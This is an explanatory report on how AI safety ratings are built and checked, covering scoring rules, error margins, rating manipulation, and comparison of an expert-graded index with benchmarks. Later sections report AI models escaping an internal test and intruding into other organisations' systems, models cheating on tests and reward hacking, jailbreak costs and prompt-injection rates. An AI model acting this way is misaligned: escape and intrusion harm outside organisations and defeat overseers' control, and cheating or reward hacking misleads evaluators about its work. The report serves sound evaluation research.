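A publisher can let readers switch between several rules for combining scores. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, which does this for ratings based on tests rather than expert opinion. The index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks to score 18 models on four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

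The researchers reword each item in several ways and also place it in an invented working environment, such as a consulting firm with memos and meeting notes. The average setting includes a model's answers to all these versions, while the worst-case setting counts only the lowest score on each item. Switching from average to worst case lowers the 18 models' scores by between 14 and 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both score 72.4 on average, but in the worst case Llama falls to 35.8 and Gemma only to 50.3. This difference would matter to a hospital whose nurses phrase the same request in many ways.

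Worst-case scoring stops a good answer to one wording from offsetting a bad answer to another, but the overall score still averages the four risks. In the paper's provider scores, Anthropic's overall 73.5 includes 85.7 for weapons and 59.8 for manipulation. The lowest score can also come from a faulty item. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten items preserved the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did.

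Users can also move a slider that makes a model's score depend on how capable it is, on the reasoning that a more capable model could do more damage:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's capability on a scale to 100, and w is the weight that the user gives to capability. Suppose one model has a safety score of 85 and a capability of 50, and a second has a safety score of 70 and a capability of 10. With w at 0, the first leads by 85 to 70. With w at 0.5, the second leads by 79 to 65, despite its lower safety score, because it is too weak to do much harm. That may be right for a regulator concerned with catastrophes, but a hospital using this rating to choose an assistant would be favoring less capable models.

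Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate 13 statements about it from 1 to 5. Twenty people gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that they understood what the score represented, 17 to the statement that they could tell which setting was on, and only ten to the statement that they understood what the score did *not* represent.

The survey is weak evidence that the design works. The researchers recruited whoever was convenient, and participants reported their own understanding without being tested on it. Even if the 21 had been a random sample, the population share for that last figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 68%. No participants saw an ordinary leaderboard for comparison. A stronger study would randomly assign people to see the dashboard or a plain table, then ask which model they would choose for a particular job and why.

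### Missing dimensions

Suppose a system scores 3 on three dimensions, and nobody has enough evidence to score the fourth. Averaging the three known scores gives 3.0, which assumes the missing score would also be 3. Using the other systems' average on that dimension, say 1.5, gives about 2.6. Counting the missing score as 0 gives 2.25.

How to treat a missing score depends on why it is missing. A gap is evidence about the system if the developer withheld a bad result, but not if a power cut stopped the test from running. The OECD handbook gives the example of rich households being less likely to report their income, and notes that no statistical test can establish whether data are missing for such a reason.

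Averaging only the available scores rewards developers for withholding bad results. If the developer knows that its true score on the fourth dimension is 1, publishing it would lower its rating from 3.0 to 2.5. Counting every gap as 0 removes that incentive but penalises small companies that couldn't afford the test. The safest course is to publish the range, here from 2.25 to 3.25, and say which scores are missing. If the organiser needs a single figure, it can fill the gap with several plausible values and report how much the rating varies. Leaving the system out is rarely an option in a small field. The handbook's rule of thumb is not to drop cases when more than 5% of the values are missing, and one company in nine is 11%.

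### Testing how far the ranking depends on these choices

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable scales, weights, rules and treatments of missing scores, and records what changes. Either X or Y can come first depending on the rule, so any winner a publisher announced would result from its choice of rule.

Readers can try different weights on the published letter grades of the AI Safety Index, although rounding makes the results approximate. Meta scores higher than Z.ai overall, but for Current Harms Z.ai has a C- and Meta has a D-. Z.ai would lead if that domain counted for more than about 44% of the total instead of a sixth, and a hospital might well want to give it that much weight.

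OpenAI's letter grade is at least as good as Google DeepMind's in all six domains, so on the letters alone no set of weights could put Google DeepMind ahead. Their order is therefore fairly robust to the choice of weights, but a different panel might have ranked them differently.

### The error margin of a gap

OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, a gap of 0.27. Because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders have to assume how much they vary. Suppose that all seven panellists graded both companies, and that their overall grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.8, a little less than one full letter. Suppose also that their grades for the two companies have a correlation of 0.6, since a strict panellist will tend to mark both down. These figures are assumptions, not findings. They give:

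standard error of the gap = √(2 × 0.8² × (1 − 0.6) / 7) ≈ 0.27

The gap is thus no larger than its standard error. The 95% range runs from −0.26 to 0.80, which includes a small lead for Google DeepMind. If the two companies were equally good, panels like this one would produce a gap of at least 0.27, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time.

If the two companies' grades were uncorrelated, the standard error of the gap between them would be higher, at 0.43, because a panellist's strictness or leniency would no longer affect both companies alike. Separate error margins for each company can therefore exaggerate the uncertainty about which ranks higher, so a publisher should give a margin for the gap itself.

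The true standard error may well be larger than 0.27, because not all seven panellists graded every domain. With three graders, the same assumptions would give 0.41. The panel would need about 27 members for a gap of 0.27 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Even a panel of that size could be wrong if its members all relied on the same faulty evidence.

OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind, but on these assumptions the panel is too small to show which company is ahead.

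### Ranks need ranges

A rank hides the gap behind it, which can be as small as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The handbook recommends publishing uncertainty bounds for ranks as well as scores. If the assumptions above held for every pair of companies, only gaps of more than 0.53 would be clear, and the ranks would look like this:

| Company | Score | Published rank | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
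| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 4–6 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 4–8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | 4–8 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 5–9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 5–9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 7–9 |

The top three are clearly separate from the rest, but the order within each group is mostly uncertain. The uncertainty ranges at the bottom are probably too wide, since grades close to an F have little room to vary.

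Declaring ties is simpler than printing ranges, but ties don't always divide companies into separate groups. Anthropic is tied with OpenAI, and OpenAI with Google DeepMind, but Anthropic is clearly ahead of Google DeepMind. A tie means only that the panel couldn't separate two companies, which may still differ in ways that matter to a buyer.

### Comparing one edition with the next

New indicators, new panellists or stricter standards can change a company's score even if the company has not changed. In Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use of AI. Panellists criticised Anthropic for its military work under the military indicator, so its Current Harms grade is not strictly comparable with the previous one.

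New indicators are the easiest of these changes to handle. The organiser can calculate the new edition's scores with and without them, and use only the scores without them to describe trends. Where panellists weight the evidence themselves, as they do for the index, they would have to give two grades. The OECD handbook advises keeping weights fixed when the aim is to follow change over time, and updating them when the aim is to set priorities.

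When a panel's membership changes, trends can be calculated from the grades of returning panellists alone. Six of the seven Summer 2026 panellists had also served on the previous panel, so the institute could do this for the domains they graded both times. This would remove the effect of newcomers, but not the effect of returning panellists changing their standards.

Panellists can reveal changes in their standards by regrading old files without seeing the old grades. Suppose a company's grade falls from 2.3 to 2.0, and the file that originally earned 2.3 now also gets 2.0. The panel has become stricter by 0.3, and the company has probably not changed. Panellists can also regrade fixed vignettes about invented companies, whose earlier grades they are less likely to remember. The vignettes need occasional replacement as the technology changes, and at least one edition should include both the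 old and new sets so that their grades can be compared.

Stricter grading is sometimes justified. A safeguard that was adequate for a chatbot in 2024 may be inadequate for a system that can break into computers by itself. A company that keeps the same safeguard has not changed its conduct, but the public is less safe. An index could publish one trend for what companies do, measured against a fixed standard, and another for whether those measures are enough for current systems.

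### Pressure on the people who publish the rating

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. It shows how a rating can go wrong when it matters to those it rates. The World Bank (2021) ended the index after several reviews of irregularities in its data. The fullest account comes from the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed some 80,000 documents for the Bank's board and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

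In 2017 the World Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials repeatedly complained about their country's rank. A draft of the 2018 report had China falling from 78th to 85th. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that aides to the Bank's president then asked what would happen if the data for China included Hong Kong. China would have ranked 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Another idea was to count only the better score of the two Chinese cities covered, Beijing and Shanghai, but this failed because the same rule would have helped other countries too.

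In the end, a small group of managers looked for data points that they could plausibly change and found three. One concerned a law on secured loans, where a change was easy to justify because experts disagreed about the law's effect. Together the changes added nearly one point to China's score, which moved it up seven places to 78th. That was also its rank the year before, so an outsider would have noticed nothing.

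The investigators conclude that the pressure on staff came from the Bank's own leaders, including Georgieva. They found no proof that the president directly ordered improper changes, and they do not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. In a statement reported in Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. Paul Romer, the economist responsible for the 2017 report, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events confirmed his earlier concern that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

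The Bank also faced financial pressure because it sold advice to governments, some of it on the rules that the index measured. Saudi Arabia was a major customer, and staff altered the country's data for the 2020 report to move it above Jordan in a list of the most improved countries. Many employees told Machen and colleagues that selling advice created a conflict of interest. An organisation that rated AI companies and also sold them safety advice would have the same conflict.

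Weak rules made the changes easier. For the 2020 report, a senior official introduced a change of method a year early after learning it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff believed this broke the Bank's policy, but none could produce a written rule against it. Many also feared losing their jobs if they objected.

Expert ratings of AI are vulnerable in similar ways. Experts often disagree, so someone who wants a particular result can usually find a respectable expert opinion that supports it. Scores are also close together, so a small change can move a company several places. An increase of 0.3 points would have lifted DeepSeek from eighth place to seventh, and one of 0.42 points would have lifted it to fifth.

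The investigators' recommendations would apply to an AI rating with few changes. The investigators advise the Bank to write down its methods and enforce them, require senior approval for changes, keep the rankings within the scoring team until they are final, and have outsiders audit the data. They also suggest releasing the underlying data so other researchers can repeat the calculation. An index with confidential grades could instead let an independent auditor repeat it, and could publish a list of every score that changed after the panel submitted it, with the reason for each change.

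## How expert perceptions fared where they could be checked

An auditor can confirm that a publisher calculated a rating correctly, but checking whether the experts were right requires measuring the same thing in another way. The best opportunities to do this are in the study of corruption and democracy. Both fields have relied on expert ratings for decades, because corrupt officials hide what they do and scholars disagree about what democracy is. But parts of each can be counted, such as money missing from a building project, bribes that citizens remember paying, or elections that a government lost.

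The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International has published the best-known rating, the Corruption Perceptions Index, since 1995. It defines corruption as the use of public office for private gain, and scores countries by combining ratings that other organisations have collected, mostly from business people and country-risk analysts. In 2005 the index drew on 16 sources and covered 159 countries (Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2006, *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption*). The World Bank publishes a similar index, which the United States has used to allocate aid. To qualify for one programme, a poor country had to score above the median, but for 46 of the 74 candidates in the first year, the margins of error were too wide to show whether they did.

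Razafindrakoto and Roubaud note that the two facts supporters of these indices cite do not show that the scores match actual corruption. Different sources agree, but they may share the same errors. The scores are also related to growth and investment, but this may be because experts assume that prosperous countries are clean.

### Missing money on Indonesian roads

*Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) is one of the most careful comparisons of perceptions with facts. It studied 477 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that built small roads in 2003 and 2004 with money from a national programme. A typical road cost about $8,800. Engineers dug ten holes at random points in each road to measure how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked about wages. The team also built four test roads to learn how much material normally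 goes to waste. After allowing for this waste, the team could not account for about 24% of what the villages claimed to have spent.

Olken also asked 3,691 adults how likely corruption was in the road project. They were ordinary residents, not experts, but they knew the village and could watch the work. About 64% said there was no likelihood of corruption. Another 9% refused to answer, and Olken counted them as suspecting corruption because interviews suggested that many felt uncomfortable making an accusation.

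Villagers suspected corruption more often where more money was missing, but the link was very weak. Where 26.4% of spending was missing rather than 24%, the share of villagers who suspected corruption was about 36.3% rather than 36%. By the same estimate, that share would be only about three percentage points higher for an average road than for one with no missing money. Errors in the engineers' figures could have weakened the link, but it became only slightly stronger when Olken divided each road's samples and prices into two sets and used one to correct for errors in the other.

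Part of the gap may come from the question, which asked about "corruption, collusion, and nepotism". A villager who thought the project's managers had hired their relatives could reasonably say yes even if no money was missing.

But the survey question cannot explain why neighbours judged the same road so differently. Men and better-educated people suspected more corruption, while relatives of the project's head suspected less. A 10% increase in schooling was associated with a rise of about 2% in the probability of suspecting corruption, while a 10% increase in missing money was associated with a rise of only 0.8%.

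The villagers tended to suspect corruption where officials had overstated the price of materials, but not where they had overstated the quantity. Most people know what a load of sand costs, but finding out how much sand is in a road requires digging, even for an engineer. On average, officials reported roughly the market price and hid almost all the missing money by overstating quantities. Olken suggests that they may have chosen the method villagers were least likely to detect.

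This also made perceptions a poor way to judge whether a policy had worked. The roads were part of a randomised experiment, which *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes in full. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, mainly by reducing the missing quantities, but villagers' suspicions hardly changed. Inviting more residents to the meetings that monitored the project did little to reduce missing spending and, if anything, made people more suspicious. Someone who had only the survey would have concluded that audits achieved little and that inviting more residents made corruption worse.

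Residents of ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption than residents elsewhere, even though less money was missing. Distrust may have led them to watch the project more closely. In mixed villages, 36% of residents said they trusted their neighbours, compared with 52% elsewhere, and attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for their spending was 22% higher. The evidence for this explanation is limited because only about 40 villages had much ethnic mixing.

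### Experts' estimates of bribery in Africa

Razafindrakoto and Roubaud tested experts' estimates of corruption against survey results. Between 2001 and 2003, national statistics offices asked 35,534 adults in the main cities of eight African countries whether they had been victims of corruption by officials in the past year. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud then asked roughly 350 researchers, development workers, senior officials and politicians to choose one of the countries and estimate what percentage of people there had said yes.

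| Country | Adults who said yes | Experts' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 8.2% | 53.4% |
| Benin | 8.7% | 53.7% |
| Togo | 9.6% | 59.2% |
| Mali | 10.1% | 49.1% |
| Senegal | 10.8% | 50.8% |
| Burkina Faso | 15.2% | 38.0% |
| Madagascar | 16.3% | 54.0% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 16.5% | 58.2% |

In the survey, 13% of residents said bribery had affected them in the past year. The experts' average estimate was 52%, and 94% of them guessed too high. They may have meant only that bribery was common, which was true. If it affected different residents each year, a rate of 13% a year would reach everyone within eight years.

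The experts also ranked the countries poorly, which exaggeration alone should not cause. They thought bribery was most common in Togo, which had the third-lowest rate, and least common in Burkina Faso, which had the third-highest. The correlation between their estimates and the survey results was −0.13. Their ranking was a poor guide to these eight countries, but with so small a sample the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6, so the study does not prove that experts can never rank countries correctly.

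The experts' political views affected their answers. Those who wanted the state to play a smaller part in the economy overestimated bribery by five or six points more than the others did, and those who thought the country had too many civil servants did so by about seven points more. Experts who exaggerated how acceptable the public found bribes also tended to exaggerate how common bribes were. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud conclude that the experts were reasoning from a coherent but mistaken picture of how "Africa works", rather than guessing at random. Still, politics explains only a small part of the experts' average error of 39 points.

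The survey of residents could also understate bribery, since people may hide bribes out of fear. The researchers doubt that this explains Togo's low figure, because residents there freely criticised their authoritarian government. Fewer than 10% said democracy worked well, compared with an average of 61% across the countries. A 2005 survey for Transparency International found a higher bribery rate of 24% in a partly different group of eight African countries, but this is still less than half the experts' estimate.

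The comparison covers only the petty bribery that citizens encounter in public offices, so it cannot show whether experts are right about embezzlement or rigged contracts, which the international indices are also meant to cover. The later English version of the study, *Are International Databases on Corruption Reliable* (2010), again emphasizes the experts' errors.

### The dispute over democratic decline

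In 2023 V-Dem reported that democracy for the average person in the world had fallen back to its 1986 level. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), asked whether facts that need little judgement show the same decline. They count a fact as objective if qualified experts with the same information would all reach the same answer. The winner's share of the vote passes this test, but whether an election was "free and fair" does not.

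They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade:

- Governing parties and leaders were losing power about as often as in the late 1990s.
- Winners' shares of votes and parliamentary seats had, if anything, fallen.
- Constitutional limits on leaders' power were stable or slightly stronger, and leaders were not evading term limits more often.
- The evidence on press freedom was mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer killed.

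Little and Meng offer two explanations for the difference from the expert ratings. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that these figures miss, or experts may have become stricter or gloomier, perhaps because the news now covers threatened democracies more. Little and Meng think changes among the experts probably explain at least some of the difference. They also argue that leaders weaken courts or the media largely to stay in power, so even subtle methods should eventually help them win elections.

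How often governments lose also depends on how popular they are, which weakens that argument. Suppose governments used to lose 30% of elections, all of them fair. Voters then become angrier and would remove 40% of governments in fair elections, but a quarter of those governments survive by bending the rules. Governments still lose 30% of elections, even though elections have become less fair.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues reply in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that such figures leave out many recent cases in which elected leaders gradually weakened courts, civil society and the press without stuffing ballot boxes. They found that Little and Meng's index of objective indicators had a correlation of 0.56 with V-Dem's scores among the least democratic countries and only 0.16 among the rest, so the two measure quite different things. Coding "objective"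 facts can also involve hidden judgements. For example, Little and Meng acknowledge that it is sometimes hard to say whether the winner of an election was the governing party's candidate.

Knutsen and colleagues also doubt that pessimism among experts could change V-Dem's scores much. The experts answer narrow questions about countries they know well, and V-Dem's index of electoral democracy combines about 20 or more of those answers with facts such as who has the right to vote. Pessimism would have to affect most experts' answers to many of the questions to lower the index substantially. But Knutsen and colleagues concede that V-Dem's statistical model probably could not correct the scores if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time.

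They therefore looked for signs of growing pessimism and found none. One check was whether experts who updated their earlier scores tended to lower them. The result is useful evidence against experts having become stricter in general, but experts who were too gloomy only about the present would have no reason to lower their scores for the past. Several of the researchers also work on V-Dem, so they were defending their own data.

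Little and Meng disagree with V-Dem less than the headline about 1986 suggests. That figure weights countries by population, whereas Little and Meng count every country equally. When countries are counted equally, V-Dem's own scores have fallen only slightly, within their margin of error. But this average can hide changes in particular countries. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's scores clearly fell in 32 countries and clearly rose in 11. Relatively few of the 32 had started among the most democratic quarter of countries.

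The objective figures are good evidence against a worldwide collapse of competitive elections, but much weaker evidence about the independence of courts or the freedom of the press, where Knutsen and colleagues think much of the damage has occurred. The tests of V-Dem's experts are evidence against a large shift in their standards, but don't confirm that their scores are correct. Little and Meng write in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they wanted to start a debate, not settle how democracy had changed.

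### When perceptions matched the facts

Direct experience helps people report what happened to them more than it helps them judge what is happening to everyone. In surveys in Madagascar's capital, fewer and fewer people reported experiencing petty bribery between 1995 and 2001, but Razafindrakoto and Roubaud report that the public was convinced corruption was rising.

General knowledge of a subject or country did not make up for missing information. In the African study, experts who said they knew a lot about governance gave estimates about six points lower than those who did not, which put them closer to the truth. But experts who said they knew the country well gave estimates about six points higher, and those who claimed both did no better than those who claimed neither. In Indonesia, Olken found no evidence that education, living near the road or any other personal trait he examined made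 villagers better at detecting missing money.

Specific questions helped when respondents had relevant knowledge to report. Villagers who suspected their village head of corruption were more likely to suspect the road project too, but they still distinguished between the two. The link between suspicion of the project and missing money was just as strong after Olken allowed for what each person thought of local officials. He also asked everyone about the president of Indonesia, much as other surveys use anchoring vignettes. Allowing for those answers made the link somewhat stronger, which suggests that part of the disagreement came from people using the scale differently. The African experts also had a precise question, but few would have seen ordinary people paying bribes.

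People judge visible outcomes better, but that can change once the people being rated know what others can see, because they can move their misconduct out of view. Officials in Java could move their theft from prices to quantities, which residents could not see. If Knutsen and colleagues are right about subtle democratic decline, elected leaders have similarly left the vote count alone and put pressure on judges, which the objective figures leave out.

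Agreement between ratings is weak evidence of accuracy when the raters rely on the same sources. The African experts' estimates correlated fairly well with the World Bank's corruption index (0.67, with both scales set to run in the same direction), but neither matched what residents reported. Some experts may have known the index, but Razafindrakoto and Roubaud think it more likely that everyone relied on a country's general reputation. They suspect that Togo's human rights record made its petty bribery look worse than it was.

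News coverage is harder to assess. Little and Meng show that reports of democratic decline have become more common, which could have made experts gloomier. But journalists would also write more about decline if there were more of it.

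## Where expert ratings of AI safety and objective indicators disagree

Outside researchers can check part of the expert panel's grading in the AI Safety Index by testing the companies' models. These tests measure only how models behave, which is a fraction of what the panel graded. Different tests also give conflicting results, and some published results contain mistakes.

### Test results that the panel saw

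The sheets for the Current Harms domain in the Summer 2026 edition included results from four collections of tests:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, has five parts. They cover resistance to attempts to extract harmful answers, social bias, and the ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.
- AIR-Bench, also hosted by Stanford, counts how often a model refuses 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies.
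- TrustLLM combines more than 30 datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.
- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard covers six risky behaviours, such as lying under pressure, answering hazardous virology questions and obeying an attacker's instructions. As Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* explains, it averages the six into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

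Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), shows how far two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of companies and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and near 0 for unrelated ones. The result depends on which model represents each company, so the rule for choosing models has to be set before calculating it. This comparison uses the one model that the Future of Life Institute listed for each company in its test results. It leaves out Meta because its model, Muse Spark, had no results.

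| Company | Model tested | Index score | Place in index | Dashboard risk score | Place on dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | 1 | 34.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2.28 | 2 | 42.3 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | 3 | 57.7 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.88 | 4 | 54.5 | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 0.87 | 5 | 56.3 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.65 | 6 | 47.1 | 3 |
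| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.47 | 7 | 60.2 | 7 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | 8 | 69.3 | 8 |

Eight companies make 28 pairs. The two rankings put 23 of them in the same order and five in the opposite order, so Kendall's τ is (23 − 5) / 28 = 0.64. Two unrelated rankings would match at least this closely about once in 64 times.

All five disagreements involve Google DeepMind or xAI, and the other six companies are in the same order in both rankings. xAI probably ranks higher on the dashboard than with the panel because Grok 4.3 had the lowest score of the eight for harmful behaviour in text games and did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.7 on virology questions. Also, none of the dashboard's six tests covers the reported sexual images of minors, which were the main reason the panel failed xAI in Current Harms.

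The other three collections also agree with the index, though less closely. A tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement:

| Tests | Agree | Disagree | Tied | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety dashboard | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0.64 |
| TrustLLM | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.57 |
| HELM Safety | 21 | 6 | 1 | 0.54 |
| AIR-Bench | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0.43 |

This only weakly supports the panel, because its members had these results when they graded. But the tests appear only in Current Harms, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. Without that domain, the order of some of the lower companies is uncertain, because the institute published only letter grades for each domain. For any scores consistent with those letters, though, τ with the dashboard would still be between 0.50 and 0.79. Most of the agreement therefore comes from grades for safety policies, governance and disclosure.

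A correlation between good policies and safer models does not show that the policies make the models safer. A rich company can afford both a large safety team and a long safety framework, so the two would often occur together even if neither affected the other.

### Tests from after the grading

Results published after 3 June make for a fairer comparison because the panel could not have seen them. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what it would cost an attacker to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions in July. Two withstood its attempts, and the other two could be made to help for under $300 each.

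The Center for AI Safety has since released CheatBench, which measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

The security company Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which follows how AI models behave as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reported on 2 December that the tracker showed large differences between models and that open-weight models did worst. One of its 17 measures is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the rates for several companies.

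| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, June evidence | C+ | C | C | F |
| FAR.AI, cost of defeating safeguards | Withstood (Claude Fable 5) | Withstood (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Under $300 (Grok 4.5) |
| CheatBench, rate of cheating | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | – | 75% (Gemini) | 78% (Grok) |
| Gray Swan, rate of reward hacking | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

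These tests support the panel's high opinion of Anthropic and OpenAI and its low opinion of xAI, but not its ranking of Google DeepMind just behind OpenAI, since Google's models did about as badly as xAI's in all three.

CheatBench also includes Meta and DeepSeek, whose models cheated in 39% and 75% of cases. Of the ten possible pairs of the five companies, seven are in the same order on CheatBench as in the index, two are in the opposite order and one is tied, so Kendall's τ is 0.5. Meta did better than Google on CheatBench, and DeepSeek did slightly better than xAI, but the index ranks both pairs the other way. With so few companies, two unrelated rankings would match this well more than one time in ten.

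The gap of 3.3 percentage points between OpenAI and Anthropic in Gray Swan's results may mean very little. The tracker used 25 scenarios for reward hacking. If each counts equally, one scenario in which a model always cheats adds four points to its rate, more than the entire gap.

Choosing a different measure can also reverse a company's position. Only 2.3% of Gray Swan's prompt injections, which are attacks that insert instructions into the material a model receives, succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That is among the best results Fakti.bg lists, but Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash has the worst listed rate of reward hacking. A hospital whose assistant will read patients' messages should care a lot about prompt injection, and it would need the result for the exact model on offer.

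Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its own safety index on 1 December. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The score draws on four public tests and a fifth that checks whether models still refuse when harmful requests use common tricks.

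The company deliberately limits this first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. It also tests commercial models through their makers' services but runs open-weight models locally, without filters. This is a reasonable way to imitate an attacker, who would not add a filter to a downloaded model. But DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their best models, so their scores would not reflect any protection that a hospital adds.

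### What happened after the panel graded

Incidents that became public after the panel graded the companies offer a rough test of the grades' predictive value. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the models had broken out of an internal test without anyone telling them to and had also entered other companies' systems. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, as early as April.

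*Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents*, an ABC report on The Pulse of NH, lists Meta and Google along with OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms that disclosed AI security incidents, but it doesn't describe the incidents at Meta or Google.

Those four companies hold the top four places in the index. If incidents had struck four of the nine companies at random, the chance that they would be exactly those four is 1 in 126. Taken at face value, the incidents would therefore suggest that the panel had the ranking upside down. (ABC wrote "firms such as", so the list may be incomplete, and Alibaba had disclosed an incident of its own before the panel graded.)

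But the number of incidents that the public hears about depends on much more than how safe a company's models are:

disclosed incidents = risky runs × chance of an incident per run × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose Company A puts its models through 10,000 risky test runs, and one in 2,000 ends in an intrusion. It notices and discloses 80% of the intrusions, so the public hears of four. Company B makes 200 such runs, and one in 100 ends in an intrusion. It notices a quarter of them and discloses half of those, so the expected number of disclosures is 0.25. Company A appears 16 times worse, although its models are 20 times less likely to cause an intrusion per run.

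The figures are invented, but the companies do differ in each of these ways. Breaking into a well-defended system takes skill, so a weak model may be harmless only because it would fail. OpenAI's intrusions began in an internal test of hacking ability with the usual guardrails removed. A company that never runs such tests cannot have a model escape from one. According to the institute's sheets, outside testers checked the safety of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta before release. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such testing, and the sheets record no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

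Even well-funded companies can fail to notice an intrusion. OpenAI's models were loose for several days before the company realised, and Anthropic learned of its April intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The April intrusions happened before the panel received its files on 3 June. They would have been highly relevant to Anthropic's grade, but neither the panel nor Anthropic knew about them when the panel graded the company.

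Disclosure varies at least as much. Researchers who reviewed 30 AI agents found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026). The companies behind those agents may have had incidents too.

The incidents do count against reading the top grades as a sign of low risk. OpenAI led the Risk Assessment domain shortly before its models attacked Hugging Face, though its grade was only a C+. In July, the panel's written comments gave readers a better idea of where trouble might start than the ranking did. Panellists had warned that companies were neglecting the risks of using new models internally. They also noted that outsiders had finished testing OpenAI's model only after a period of broad internal use.

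A fair future test would compare companies' intrusion rates rather than their intrusion counts. Each company would report how many risky runs it made and how many ended in an intrusion, and an outside auditor would check the logs. If Anthropic had a higher rate than companies with similarly capable models, that would be evidence against its first-place ranking.

### Six questions to ask about a disagreement

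When an expert rating and an objective indicator disagree, one of them may be wrong, but usually there are other explanations to rule out first:

1. Do they rate the same object? One may rate a company and the other a model, with or without its filters.
2. Do they refer to the same date? A company can release several models between two editions of an index.
3. Do they mean the same thing by safety? Refusing harmful requests, keeping to a task and having an honest whistleblowing policy are all different.
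4. Did the experts already have the test results? If so, agreement proves little, and a disagreement means that the experts gave other evidence more weight.
5. Could the model recognise the test? This would normally make its behaviour look better than it is, so it can explain a good test result beside a poor rating but rarely the reverse.
6. Did exposure differ? This matters most for incidents, which depend on how much people use, test and watch a system.

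Alibaba Cloud, for example, received a D- overall, even though its Qwen model had the highest HELM Safety score of the eight, at 0.98, and the panel called the company's benchmark performance stronger than expected.

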